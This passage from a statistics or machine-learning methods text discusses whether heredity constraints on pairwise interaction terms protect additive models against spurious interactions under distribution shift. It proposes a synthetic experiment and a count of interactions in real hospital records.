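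Spurious pairs that arise by accident probably belong mostly in the second row. Suppose half of the film reviews that contain the word "jaw" use it in "jaw dropping" and are all positive, while only half of the others are positive. Then 75% of all reviews with "jaw" are positive, so the phrase has given the word a main effect. The same happens to "dropping" if it occurs mostly in this phrase. For a spurious pair to have no parents, the effect of each feature has to change direction depending on the other feature and average out to zero. This is unlikely to happen exactly by chance, but it does happen when people balance a data set for single features.

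### A direct test under distribution shift

To test whether heredity guards against unstable combinations, a researcher would fit the same model with and without the rule and compare the two after the data distribution changes. None of the studies above did this. Yang and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues compared models with and without heredity, but tested them on data from the same source as the training data. Qiu and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar changed the distribution, but studied networks without a heredity rule.

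*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) is closest in subject because it concerns how additive models with pairwise terms perform outside their training distribution. GAMI-Net and EBM are both such models, but comparing them would not isolate the effect of heredity.

A suitable experiment could use independent features that are equally likely to be −1 or +1. The outcome would be the sum of stable main effects, one genuine product with a coefficient of 1, and one planted product with a coefficient of 1 in the training data and 0 in the test data. The researcher would decide whether the features in each product also have main effects. With unlimited data, learning the planted product would add 1 to the mean squared error on the test data, and so would missing the genuine one.

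| Parents of planted product | Parents of genuine product | Added error without heredity | Added error with strict heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Both | 1 | 1 |
| None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Both | None | 1 | 2 |

Strict heredity helps only in the first case, where the genuine product has parents and the planted one does not. Strict heredity doubles the added error in the last case, which resembles a choice between a simple shortcut and exclusive-or.

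The experiment would be informative because real data are limited and most methods are less strict, so it should vary the sample size and include the hierarchical lasso and GAMI-Net, each with its heredity rule on and off. The researcher should tune every model only on held-out training data, since tuning on the changed distribution would reveal which product was planted. A third version of each model, which excludes as many pairs as the heredity rule does but picks them at random, would show whether any benefit comes from heredity or just from fewer interactions.

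Measuring how often each row of the table occurs in practice requires actual records, not artificial data. A researcher could fit the same pairwise model to records from different hospitals or years, find the interactions whose coefficients change substantially, and count how many have both parents, one or none. Li and colleagues made the corresponding count for real interactions in factorial experiments. If most of the interactions that change have both parents, strict heredity would remove few of them.
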